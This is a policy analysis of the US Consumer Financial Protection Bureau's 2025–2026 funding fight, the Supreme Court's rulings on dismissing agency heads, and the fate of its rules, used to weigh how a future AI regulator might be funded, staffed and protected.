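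Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest answer on 13 March 2026, in a case brought by three nonprofit organisations. On the missing letter, the government had argued that the Act requires the Federal Reserve to pay but does not require the director to ask, so any complaint should go to the Reserve. Davila agreed that the text leaves a gap, but he put the duty to ask on the director, who is responsible for keeping the bureau running. He also found that the director of one agency has no authority to decide whether another institution has earnings.

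On the meaning of the phrase, Davila found that dictionaries also define "earnings" as income of any kind, and that the rest of Dodd-Frank gave little guidance. If the case had depended on vocabulary alone, it would have been close. His other reasons are harder to answer:

- The Office of Legal Counsel deducted interest but no other expenses, which is not how anyone normally calculates a profit. The Reserve does not even publish that figure.
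- The Reserve had kept paying the bureau throughout its losses. Its chair, Jerome Powell, told senators in February 2025 that the law was "very clear" that it had to.
- The bureau itself had argued in a 2024 case that the phrase meant income.
- The new reading would cut off the bureau's money at unpredictable times, probably including economic crises, when borrowers most need protection.

The plaintiffs also warned that the Federal Reserve might hesitate to raise interest rates if doing so could defund the bureau. The judge noted this concern but did not rely on it.

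Davila decided the case even though the government was by then arguing that it no longer mattered. The Federal Reserve's accumulated losses had fallen slightly, by $118 million, so the Reserve was profitable again by the government's own definition.

The third ruling came on 25 September 2026, in a lawsuit by 22 states and the District of Columbia. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*, Judge Ann Aiken held that "combined earnings" means gross revenue before expenses, and that Vought had violated both the statute and the separation of powers. The states had also sued the Federal Reserve Board, which was not a party to Davila's case, and Aiken declared that the Board must pay what the director determines the bureau needs. The Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit* says that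 Mark Paoletta, Vought's successor as acting director, now has the duty to request the money.

The government never appealed Jackson's ruling on funding, and in June 2026 an appeals court upheld the underlying injunction (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). The government appealed Davila's decision on 11 May. It was unclear whether it would contest the meaning of "earnings" or only the order's unlimited duration (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit*, 2026). In the states' case, the government had filed no notice of appeal by 10 November. A higher court could still read "earnings" as profit.

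### Where the design was weak

Congress funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve because it blamed the financial crisis partly on regulators' unreliable budgets. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Rise Economy v. Vought*, which summarizes a brief for Christopher Dodd, Barney Frank and other members of Congress, cites Dodd's description of the funding as working "automatically". But the money came only as long as the director wanted it. In 2010 the obvious threat was a hostile Congress. The bureau's supporters expected its director to defend it, and nobody wrote a rule for a director who wanted to close it.

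The rejected House bill would have avoided some of this trouble. It required the Federal Reserve to transfer an amount equal to 10 per cent of its total expenses, and it did not mention earnings or let the director choose the amount. Under that bill, Vought could not have stopped the money by failing to send a letter, and the Reserve's losses would not have affected the transfer. But he could still have left the money unspent. A funding rule can provide an agency with money, but making the agency do its work requires other laws and courts willing to enforce them.

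The court victories have the same limit. Davila ordered the bureau to request "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary", which leaves a hostile director free to determine that very little is necessary. A judge could reject an absurdly low figure but would find it much harder to decide whether the bureau needs $300 million or $400 million. Congress can also cut the cap again. In July 2026, shortly before he left the post, Vought urged a House panel to limit the bureau's funding further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

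### The case for yearly appropriations

Someone can accept the critics' case for a yearly budget and still want the bureau to exist. The American Action Forum argues from two budgeting principles. The first is that all claims on public money should compete on equal terms, so that Congress can decide whether a dollar does more good at the bureau or elsewhere. The second is that Congress should check that agencies spend efficiently and on the job it gave them. A yearly budget gives legislators a regular occasion to do both. Zywicki's argument about information supports this, because an agency that has to ask for money also has to listen to complaints about its rules.

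The bureau was better protected than the securities and derivatives regulators, but no better than the bank regulators. Wilmarth showed that four other federal financial regulators also operate outside the appropriations process, so the think tank goes too far in saying that the bureau's funding gave it a favoured status over the other financial regulators.

The think tank is right that the arrangement made the bureau vulnerable in a new way, since a director could cut off its income without a vote in Congress. But appropriations might not have saved it, because in 2025 the Trump administration also withheld money that Congress had appropriated for other purposes, including foreign aid. Yearly appropriations would have given both the bureau's supporters and its opponents in Congress something to bargain with, and the opponents controlled at least one chamber for most of the bureau's life.

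### Four ways to pay for AI oversight

The American and British testing institutes run on ordinary government money. This has advantages for a new body. No developer pays its salaries, and elected politicians can expand it quickly if a model causes alarm, though they can also shrink it just as quickly. Even the $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act would reach the American institute, CAISI, only if Congress later appropriated it.

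New York's charge on large developers does not make its new office, DIGIT, independent of the legislature. The state's constitution forbids it to pay out money without an appropriation, so the legislature still controls DIGIT's budget. Similarly, the federal securities regulator collects fees that cover its costs, but Congress still votes on its budget every year. The charge spares DIGIT from competing with schools and hospitals for tax revenue, but a governor and legislature who turned against the office could still cut its budget.

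Congress could fund a federal AI regulator through a levy and let it spend the money without annual approval. The constitutional risk looks small after *CFPB v. CFSA*. Orrick's *Ninth Circuit upholds FHFA funding structure against constitutional challenge* (2026) reports that an appeals court has since upheld the funding of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which comes from assessments on the companies it regulates, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

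Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes charging the companies that supply computing power instead of the developers. These companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses their machines. The levy would therefore also cover foreign models and models with freely downloadable weights whenever they ran on American infrastructure, and no developer would gain much influence by paying it. The regulator would set its own budget with its supervising agency's approval, and the law would set upper and lower bounds on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing power.

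The lower bound addresses the problem that cut off the bureau's income in 2025, but only if the law requires someone to collect the levy. Spreading the charge is difficult because a few companies provide most of the computing power, some of them also build frontier models, and some developers run their own data centres. If the levy applied only to computing power sold to other companies, developers could avoid part of it by building more data centres of their own. The law would therefore have to put a price on the computing power they supply to themselves.

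The strictest proposal comes from Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They would split oversight into three parts and fund each separately. The people who decide what counts as a safe or properly tested model would receive no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations.

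They cite the credit-rating industry as a warning. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that grade them, and this damaged public trust in the 2008 crisis. The comparison only partly fits a compulsory levy, because a bond issuer could switch to a more generous agency, whereas a developer cannot choose another regulator. But a regulator may still be lenient with the companies that fund it. Leniency would do the most damage in setting standards, because a weak standard makes every later test easier to pass.

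The proposal does not specify who would provide the neutral money. Congress is the obvious candidate, but relying on it would bring back the yearly budget fight. Charities could contribute, but some of the largest private donors to AI safety have owned shares in AI companies. A workable compromise would be to fund standards through a multiyear appropriation and testing through a levy. Writing standards takes few people, so the part that depends on Congress would cost little.

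### When a handful of firms pay the whole bill

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority spreads its levy over tens of thousands of firms, so it loses little if one refuses to pay. A levy on large frontier AI developers would fall on only a handful of companies, so one refusal could leave the oversight body short of money.

Suppose an AI office employs 20 engineers. Thomas puts the going rate for a good one at roughly $1 million a year, so their pay comes to $20 million. Other staff, computing and premises cost another $10 million. Five developers, with invented revenues totaling $100 billion, share the $30 million bill.

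| Developer | Yearly revenue | Charge if all pay equally | Charge by revenue | Charge by revenue if A stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $6 million | $15 million | nothing |
| B | $30 billion | $6 million | $9 million | $18 million |
| C | $15 billion | $6 million | $4.5 million | $9 million |
| D | $4 billion | $6 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| E | $1 billion | $6 million | $0.3 million | $0.6 million |

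If every developer were charged the same amount, the smallest would pay 0.6 per cent of its revenue, fifty times the rate of the largest. Charging by revenue is fairer, but it would make the office depend on company A for half its income. New York's Act doesn't specify a formula, so DIGIT will have to set one by rule.

The $15 million charge means little to A, which earns that much in less than three hours. A has much more reason to care about the 20 engineers the charge pays for. If A lobbies for a smaller budget, it will probably do so to reduce scrutiny, so keeping the charge low will not win its goodwill. A could also refuse to pay while it challenges the charge in court, and the office would have to find $15 million elsewhere or start dismissing people. The other developers would then have a reason to side with the office, since their bills would double if A did not have to pay.

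The law can remove much of this leverage. It can require developers to pay in advance and dispute the bill afterwards, and let the office bill the other developers for any shortfall. It can also let the office build up a reserve of, say, a year's costs. But after Vought's first request for zero, it should also require the official in charge to collect the levy whatever the reserve's balance.

A levy on computing power would spread the same bill more widely, but its revenue would depend on how much the country spent on computing power. If that were $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.01 per cent would raise the $30 million. If the law set the bounds at 0.008 and 0.02 per cent, the office would receive between $24 million and $60 million. If spending then fell by half, the range would become $12 million to $30 million, and the office could keep its staff only by charging the maximum. The bureau's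 funding was similarly exposed to the Federal Reserve's losses, which were unrelated to the bureau's workload. A minimum in dollars, indexed to engineers' pay, would protect the office better than a minimum percentage.

Besides money, an AI regulator needs access to developers' models. Without that access, even twenty well-paid engineers can do little. Nguyen and colleagues find that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. The researchers want every agreement to tie several years of funding to access, including access to models a company uses only internally, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either one. The bureau did not need to negotiate for access because the law already gave its examiners the right to inspect a lender's records.

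## Can the head of an oversight body be protected from dismissal?

Congress can no longer restrict the president's power to dismiss the head of a federal agency that writes and enforces rules for private companies. The Supreme Court ended the bureau director's protection from dismissal in 2020 and extended the principle to most other federal regulators in June 2026. The Federal Reserve is the one clear exception. Losing this protection mattered as much to the bureau as its funding did. Vought could stop requesting the bureau's funds only because President Trump had dismissed the previous director, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025, about twenty months before Chopra's term was due to end.

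### Fixed terms, directors and commissions

Legislatures usually combine for-cause protection with a fixed term so that a regulator can rule against powerful companies without losing her job. The Supreme Court explained in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that when a president can dismiss an official at will, a fixed term limits how long she can serve but doesn't guarantee that she will serve that long.

With for-cause protection, Chopra could have stayed until October 2026. But Kathleen Kraninger, whom Trump appointed in his first term, could also have stayed until December 2023, almost three years into Joe Biden's presidency. On his first day in office, Biden asked her to resign, and she did.

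Congress gave the bureau one director, whereas the FTC has five seats, with staggered seven-year terms and no more than three members from one party. A director can issue an order the same day, but a commission first needs a majority to agree. If the commissioners want to meet, federal law normally requires a week's public notice, though a majority can shorten it. That delay could be serious if a developer had just reported losing control of a model. It is also clearer who is responsible for a decision when one director makes it than when five commissioners vote on it.

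In return, a commission's policy should change more slowly. With five seats and seven-year terms, a term expires about every 17 months, so a president would fill about three seats in four years. But control of the FTC could shift much faster, because its chair customarily resigns when the other party wins the White House. Lina Khan's departure in early 2025 left two Democrats and two Republicans, so Trump needed only one Senate confirmation for a Republican majority. At the FTC, for-cause protection mainly preserved a minority of two commissioners, who could see the agency's files and object in public until Trump dismissed them both that March.

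### Why the bureau's director lost protection

Seila Law, a California law firm, refused to give the bureau documents for an investigation, arguing that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), five of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss the director.

Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a president. He reasoned that a president cannot enforce every law alone, and can answer to voters for his subordinates' work only if he can dismiss them. The Court had allowed two exceptions to this power of dismissal, for expert bodies with several members and for lesser officials with narrow duties. Neither exception covered a single director who could write rules, decide cases and seek large penalties.

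Roberts refused to add a third exception. Congress had almost never given so much power to one official protected from dismissal, and some presidents might never choose a director because of the five-year term. He thought the bureau's independent funding made this worse, since it removed another means of control.

Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that a president can supervise one director more easily than five commissioners. She was probably right in practice, but the majority relied more on history and the danger of concentrated power. Seven justices agreed to strike out only the for-cause clause, so the bureau kept all its powers.

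For the next six years, a bipartisan commission looked like the safe choice for anyone designing a new federal regulator.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the end of protected commissions

Commissions owed their protection from dismissal to *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court case. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. The justices unanimously held the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive.

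Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats Trump dismissed from the FTC, relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when she sued to get her job back. The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, found that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them itself, sues them, and chooses which remedy to seek. A federal AI regulator with New York's powers to write rules and seek penalties would fall within this ruling, however many members it had.

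Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention dismissal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years. Presidents already influenced the FTC by naming its chair and shaping its budget. She argued that a rule requiring party balance is nearly worthless without protection from dismissal, because a president can remove every member from the other party.

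Roberts answered that officials insulated from the president are still subject to politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. The bureau's funding was meant to prevent that dependence too, but an agency free of both the president and Congress has almost no elected overseer, which had worried him in *Seila Law*.

The majority did not decide whether lower-ranking officials and career staff can be protected from dismissal. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the ruling could be used to argue that a president can dismiss them too. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad". Protecting staff could matter more for AI oversight than protecting any director, since the people best able to judge a model's dangers are likely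 to be technical staff, and they may be reluctant to report an unwelcome result if they could be fired for it.

Roberts also left open the possibility of protection for bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress could argue that an independent CAISI that still tested models only by agreement would not be enforcing the law against anyone. The argument would be weaker if the institute could compel a developer to hand over a model. Even without that power, its protection would be uncertain. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the agencies the ruling might change.

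Congress could instead put the testers in the legislative branch, alongside its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. Testers there could embarrass a developer but could not order it to do anything.

### Could an AI regulator share the Federal Reserve's exception?

On the same day, the justices voted 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* to keep the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor, in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The majority held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. It also set a substantial threshold for "cause", so that a president cannot use a minor misstep as a pretext for replacing a governor with a more agreeable one. It did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true or would justify dismissing her.

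The majority based the Federal Reserve's exception on history. Early Congresses chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept them largely free of presidential control because they feared that politicians would manipulate the currency. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as part of that tradition. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should be protected when political interference also harms other government work. Her question is a good one, but an AI regulator has no similar historical precedent, and under the majority's reasoning, the danger AI might pose would not make up for that.

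Putting an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve would probably not protect its head from dismissal either. The bureau has formally been part of the Reserve from the start, but its director still lost protection. Roberts also warned in a footnote that the decision did not suggest Congress could give the Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy. Safety rules for training frontier models have little to do with monetary policy, though the Reserve can use its existing powers to check how banks use AI.

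### What one dismissal did to the bureau

After Chopra's dismissal, the administration tried to fire most of the bureau's staff, ended its office lease and stopped nearly all its work. With the shutdown stalled in the courts, Vought began using the bureau to pursue conservative policies, according to *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's curious resurgence* (Reiter, 2026). He issued a rule that makes it harder for immigrants to get loans and stepped up supervision of small lenders serving low-income communities. A spokesperson said Vought was returning the bureau to its legal limits after the "thuggery" of earlier administrations. In July 2026, Vought asked a House panel to limit the bureau's funding and said the agency should not "exist in its current form", Law360 reported.

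Policy had already reversed once while the director still had protection. When Richard Cordray, the first director, resigned in November 2017, he promoted his chief of staff to deputy director, because under Dodd-Frank the deputy fills in when the director is absent. Trump used a general law on vacancies to appoint Mulvaney instead, and a judge refused to stop him. For-cause protection only helps while the director stays in office, so the law also needs to specify who takes over.

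Vought's term as acting director ended on 1 August 2026. Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, replaced him, according to Berry's *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (2026). Paoletta was still in charge in late September. Trump has nominated Brian Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One who was the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. Democrats objected that Johnson was too close to the industry, but the Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 on 17 September to send his nomination to the full Senate, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026).

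### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies several tools that the ruling appears to leave available to Congress. Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) before a commission acts, or require more than a simple majority for its decisions.

Suppose a five-member AI commission, with no more than three members from one party, needed four votes to issue an order. The president could dismiss both opposition members, but the remaining three could not issue one until the Senate confirmed a fourth member. This would make it harder for a president to turn the commission against a company he disliked, though he could look for a compliant nominee from outside his party.

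The same rule would make it easy for him to shut the commission down by leaving seats empty. Trump's dismissal of one member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025 left that agency without a quorum for most of the year. A paralysed commission would benefit developers if they can release models unless it objects, but it would block their releases if they need its permission, in which case they will lobby to have the seats filled. A sensible law would require a four-vote majority only for new orders, and let staff continue to collect incident reports and enforce existing rules without a vote.

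Senate confirmation gives legislators some influence over who leads an agency, and they can require it for lower-ranking officials too. It is a weak check when the president's party controls the Senate, and acting officials can serve for a long time without it. The bureau had only acting directors from Chopra's dismissal until at least late September 2026. Congress could allow only a career deputy to fill a vacancy, and state explicitly that the general law on vacancies does not apply. That would prevent a repeat of Mulvaney's appointment, but an opposition Senate could then keep a president's choice out indefinitely.

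Procedural rules are another option. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general laws on how agencies must make rules or decide cases. A duty to gather evidence, invite comment and give reasons applies to every director, including one the president has just installed. The same duty also slows down a good regulator, which is a drawback when developers release new models every few months.

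### State agencies and private boards

*Slaughter* interprets the part of the federal Constitution that creates the presidency, so states can still protect their own officials from dismissal if their constitutions allow it. New York has not done this for its AI office, DIGIT. The governor can dismiss the head of the Department of Financial Services at will, which leaves DIGIT about as exposed to a hostile governor as the bureau is to a hostile president. The elected attorney general provides some balance.

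States can partly fill the gap when a federal regulator retreats. *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026) reports that states were expanding their enforcement of financial law in mid-2026 while the bureau waited for a director. But Congress can preempt state AI laws, and few states can afford a large technical staff. State officials may also be reluctant to offend developers who pay a lot of tax there.

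The president cannot directly dismiss the directors of a private board. But if the board's rules bind companies, a government agency has to supervise it, as the SEC supervises FINRA. The president can probably now dismiss that agency's leaders at will, and could put pressure on the board through them. The industry may also gain influence over the board, depending on how the directors are chosen.

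### Elected control and political favours

Supporters of *Slaughter* argue that in a democracy, elected officials should control regulators. Caruso (2026), writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, says in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that officials protected from dismissal could set policy, bring cases and judge disputes with "no meaningful check on their power". This overstates the problem, since courts reviewed these officials' decisions and Congress could change their powers. But she has a point about accountability. An AI regulator would have to decide, for example, how long to delay a model that could help doctors to reduce the risk that someone uses it to build a weapon. Expertise can inform that decision but cannot determine how much risk the public should accept.

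A president who can dismiss the head of a regulator could use the regulator to reward or punish particular companies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, raised this danger in a separate opinion. He wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but that the president can now direct several agencies against it at once.

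Frontier AI is especially vulnerable to this kind of abuse because it has so few developers. A rule for lenders affects thousands of firms, many of which will protest if it is unfair. An official overseeing AI could choose a computing threshold that covers one company but not its rival, or take longer to review one company's model. Not creating an AI regulator would not remove the danger, since the White House restricted model releases in June 2026 without one.

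Elected control is easier to defend for general rules than for decisions about a single company. Voters can read a published rule and punish the president for it, but they are unlikely to hear about it if the White House phones the regulator to ask for a delay to one developer's model. Congress could leave general policy to the president's appointees while requiring a bipartisan vote, published reasons and a record of White House contacts for any order aimed at one company. It could also give the company a quick appeal to a federal court, whose judges the president cannot dismiss. The right to appeal would do much less about favouritism, because a company that gets lenient treatment has no reason to appeal, and members of the public usually cannot sue over that treatment.

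## What did the power to write binding rules achieve, and how long did the rules last?

The bureau's most important rule, which requires mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can repay, has been in force since January 2014. Most of the more ambitious rules it later wrote on its own initiative failed because courts blocked them, Congress repealed them or new directors abandoned them. A federal AI regulator would face the same obstacles, and its rules would have to cover products that change every few months.

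### Rules Congress ordered and rules the bureau chose to write

Dodd-Frank required the bureau to write many of its rules. Besides the mortgage rule, Brown and Silberman list one on the price of sending money abroad and one on customers' rights over their own financial data (open banking). Congress had set the aim of these rules and left the details to the bureau.

The bureau could also act on its own initiative. Its broadest power let it ban practices that were unfair, deceptive or abusive. The U.S. Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024) limits what the bureau can call "unfair" or "abusive" but does not define "deceptive".

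- **Unfair:** the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A bank that keeps taking payments a customer has cancelled would probably meet this test.
- **Deceptive:** under a test the FTC set out in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. An example is a "free" account with a monthly charge.
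- **Abusive:** the practice interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of her lack of understanding, her inability to protect her own interests, or her reasonable trust that the firm is acting for her. A loan company might do this by inviting borrowers to rely on its advice and then recommending whatever earns it the most.

The bureau based its payday lending rule on this power. It used narrower powers in other parts of the law for its rules on late fees, overdrafts and payment apps.

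### How a rule is made, and how opponents can undo it

If a planned rule could seriously affect many small firms, the bureau must first consult some of them through a review panel. It then publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and answers the important ones when it issues the final rule. An agency can sometimes skip these steps by issuing an "interim final rule". According to Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*, the bureau was reportedly considering this shortcut for open banking in December 2025, when it expected to run out of money, but returned to the normal procedure after its funding resumed.

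The bureau must also consider a rule's costs and benefits. Melear objects that "consider" is too weak, and wants Congress to require a full published analysis under White House guidelines. President Trump has since imposed a stricter standard by executive order, though a later president could withdraw it. Dodd-Frank also requires the bureau to publish an assessment of every significant rule within five years of its taking effect.

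Opponents often sue as soon as a rule is final. Brown and Silberman report that trade associations sued over virtually every binding rule the bureau issued under President Biden, often in a Texas court known as friendly to industry. Brown and Silberman propose sending all such cases to the federal appeals court in Washington, which specializes in disputes about agencies.

Other financial regulators can ask the Financial Stability Oversight Council to set aside a bureau rule. Under the U.S. Code, they must first try to settle their concerns with the bureau, and they must file a petition within ten days of the rule's publication. The council then has 45 days to decide, or up to 90 if it suspends the rule in the meantime.

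The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a more powerful tool. Congress can repeal a new rule with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. It has 60 working days to act, and this period restarts in the next session for rules issued late in the previous one. A new Congress and president can therefore repeal rules from roughly the last five months of the old administration. After a repeal, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorizes it. The Act does not define that phrase, and courts have barely considered it, so a cautious agency may avoid the subject.

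### The mortgage rule, which lasted

Congress ordered the mortgage rule in July 2010, the bureau issued it in January 2013, and it took effect on 10 January 2014. A lender must decide in good faith, from verified documents, that the borrower can repay. If it does not, it may owe damages, and the borrower can use the failure as a defence against foreclosure. A lender that makes a "qualified mortgage", a safer type of loan, is presumed to have complied. A loan could qualify if the borrower's debt payments were no more than 43 per cent of income, or under a temporary exemption for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy.

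The CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) looked at mortgages from 2005 to 2007 that went into foreclosure within two years. About 50 to 60 per cent had features that the rule now restricts or excludes from the protected category, such as little or no proof of the borrower's income. But lenders had largely stopped making these loans before the rule existed, and 97 to 99 per cent of the loans made in 2013 would have qualified for protection. The rule's main value may be to stop such loans from returning during the next boom, but data from a cautious market cannot show whether the rule will do that.

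The effects researchers could measure were mostly on borrowers outside the protected category. The bureau found that the rule displaced 63 to 70 per cent of the home-purchase loans that nine large lenders would otherwise have approved for people above the 43 per cent line who did not qualify another way. The displaced loans were 1.5 to 2 per cent of the lenders' home-purchase loans. Late payments in this group did not fall, so the bureau concluded that lenders were probably avoiding lawsuits, not just turning away people who could not pay.

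DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, studied mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. They estimated that the rule eliminated 15 per cent of the affected market in its first year and pushed another 20 per cent of the loans below the line. Their estimate that interest rates rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points is more reliable than the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate, because the two companies could not buy the loans on either side of the line. The bureau had predicted the rise in rates almost exactly, but had expected only a relatively small number of borrowers to lose access to credit. The researchers also estimated that the shift to smaller debts would have reduced defaults only slightly during the housing crisis.

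Lenders still have to check that borrowers can repay, but in December 2020 the bureau replaced the 43 per cent limit with a test based on the price of the loan. The temporary exemption ended in October 2022.

### Five rules that did not last

Dodd-Frank told the bureau to study arbitration clauses, which send customers' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and allowed it to restrict them if the study supported doing so. The rule it issued in July 2017 banned clauses that stopped customers from suing as a group. *Congress Should Use the Congressional Review Act*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the bureau had completely misread its own study. Keith Noreika, the acting head of one bank regulator, suggested that the rule might endanger banks. The bureau's director, Richard Cordray, replied that there was "no basis" for this and threatened a legal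 challenge if the council overturned the rule, Insurance Journal (2017) reported. Noreika's agency did not file a petition within the ten-day limit, so the council never voted. Congress repealed the rule that autumn by a single vote in the Senate. For-cause protection had let Cordray, a Democratic appointee, issue the rule under a Republican president and Congress, but it did not prevent the repeal.

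In October 2017 the bureau issued its payday lending rule. The rule required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and it stopped lenders from trying to take money from a borrower's account after two failed attempts, since each attempt can trigger a bank fee. Congress did not overturn the rule, but a new director removed the repayment check in 2020, and a lawsuit by payday lenders delayed the limit on withdrawal attempts until 30 March 2025. Two days before that date, the bureau announced that it would not prioritize enforcing the limit, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB will not enforce small-dollar rule* (2025). A bureau spokesman said staff were needed for more "pressing threats to consumers". In CU Times' *CFPB Pulls Back on Payday Loan Rule Enforcement* (2025), a consumer advocate complained that the agency was refusing to enforce its own law.

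In March 2024 the bureau lowered the standard cap on large companies' credit card late fees to $8, from about $30 for a first missed payment. A Texas judge suspended the rule days before it was to take effect that May. In April 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, joined the banks in asking him to cancel it, and he did. Melear argues that Congress never clearly authorized such a cap. But a 2009 law says late fees must be "reasonable and proportional" and tells the regulator to set standards, so the bureau had authority over the fees, and the dispute was about how low it could set the cap.

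Congress repealed the other two rules in May 2025. One, issued in December 2024, would have made large banks limit overdraft fees to $5, charge only enough to cover their costs, or treat overdrafts like other loans. The Senate voted against it on 27 March, according to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review*. The other rule let the bureau's examiners inspect the largest digital payment apps. It took effect on 9 January 2025, the Congressional Research Service notes, and lasted four months. Technology companies had already sued, but they might have lost, according to *A Constitutional Crisis Narrowly Averted*, a Federalist Society article opposing the rule.

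How the rules ended depended partly on when they were issued. In 2025, the new Congress could use the fast procedure to repeal the other two rules, but the late-fee rule was too old. A future director could try an $8 late-fee cap again, but would need a new law to bring back the overdraft rule in much the same form.

| Rule | Proposed | Final | Months between | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
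| Mortgage: ability to repay | May 2011 | January 2013 | 20 | In force since 2014, amended |
| Arbitration | May 2016 | July 2017 | 14 | Repealed by Congress in 2017 |
| Payday lending | June 2016 | October 2017 | 16 | Half removed in 2020, half not a priority for enforcement |
| Credit card late fees | February 2023 | March 2024 | 13 | Cancelled by a court in 2025 |
| Digital payments | November 2023 | November 2024 | 12 | Repealed by Congress in 2025 |
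| Overdraft fees | January 2024 | December 2024 | 11 | Repealed by Congress in 2025 |

### Did an order from Congress make rules last longer?

Rules that Congress ordered probably lasted longer, though an order protected a rule's existence better than its contents. The mortgage rule and the rule on sending money abroad, both ordered by Congress, have been in force for more than a decade. Brown and Silberman count three Biden-era rules that courts blocked and two that Congress repealed before a court could act. The only one that judges upheld was a rule Congress had ordered in 2010, which required lenders to report data on their loans to small businesses.

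Even so, no lender has yet had to comply with the small business lending rule. The bureau issued the rule only in 2023, after a lawsuit forced it to adopt a timetable. In 2026 the bureau cut the rule back, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, and lenders now have until 1 January 2028 to comply, more than 17 years after Congress ordered the rule. Congress also ordered the open banking rule in 2010. The bureau finalized that rule in October 2024 and began reconsidering it the following year.

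The mortgage rule arrived much faster because of a clause in Dodd-Frank. If the bureau had not issued the rule by January 2013, the duty to check borrowers' ability to repay would have taken effect anyway. Lenders wanted a rule because they would otherwise have had only the statute's outline of a qualified mortgage to guide them. The duty to report small business loans had no such default, and the bureau told lenders in 2011 that they could wait for its rule, so delay did not hurt them. An AI law could copy the mortgage clause by imposing a general safety duty on a fixed date and letting the regulator define what satisfies it.

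The comparison involves only a few rules, and a rule's age may matter as much as whether Congress ordered it. Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may prefer to keep it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the bureau considered removing optional parts of its rule on how lenders pay their loan officers, but concluded that some were important to keep.

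### What the bureau is rewriting in 2026

Rulemaking at the CFPB has remained active under leaders who want less regulation. Its July 2026 agenda lists 20 planned rules. A plan to cut the agency's staff severely would still leave 125 people in the division that writes rules, more than in any other division except operations. The bureau told Congress in its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) that it had withdrawn more than a dozen final and proposed rules and nearly 70 guidance documents.

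Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) describes plans to reconsider what remains of the payday rule, revisit the mortgage rule and clarify what counts as unfair, deceptive or abusive. The bureau may change which car lenders, debt collectors, credit-reporting companies and money-transfer firms it supervises. A new open banking proposal had gone to the White House for review by early August, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The bureau was also preparing to ask the public about late fees again.

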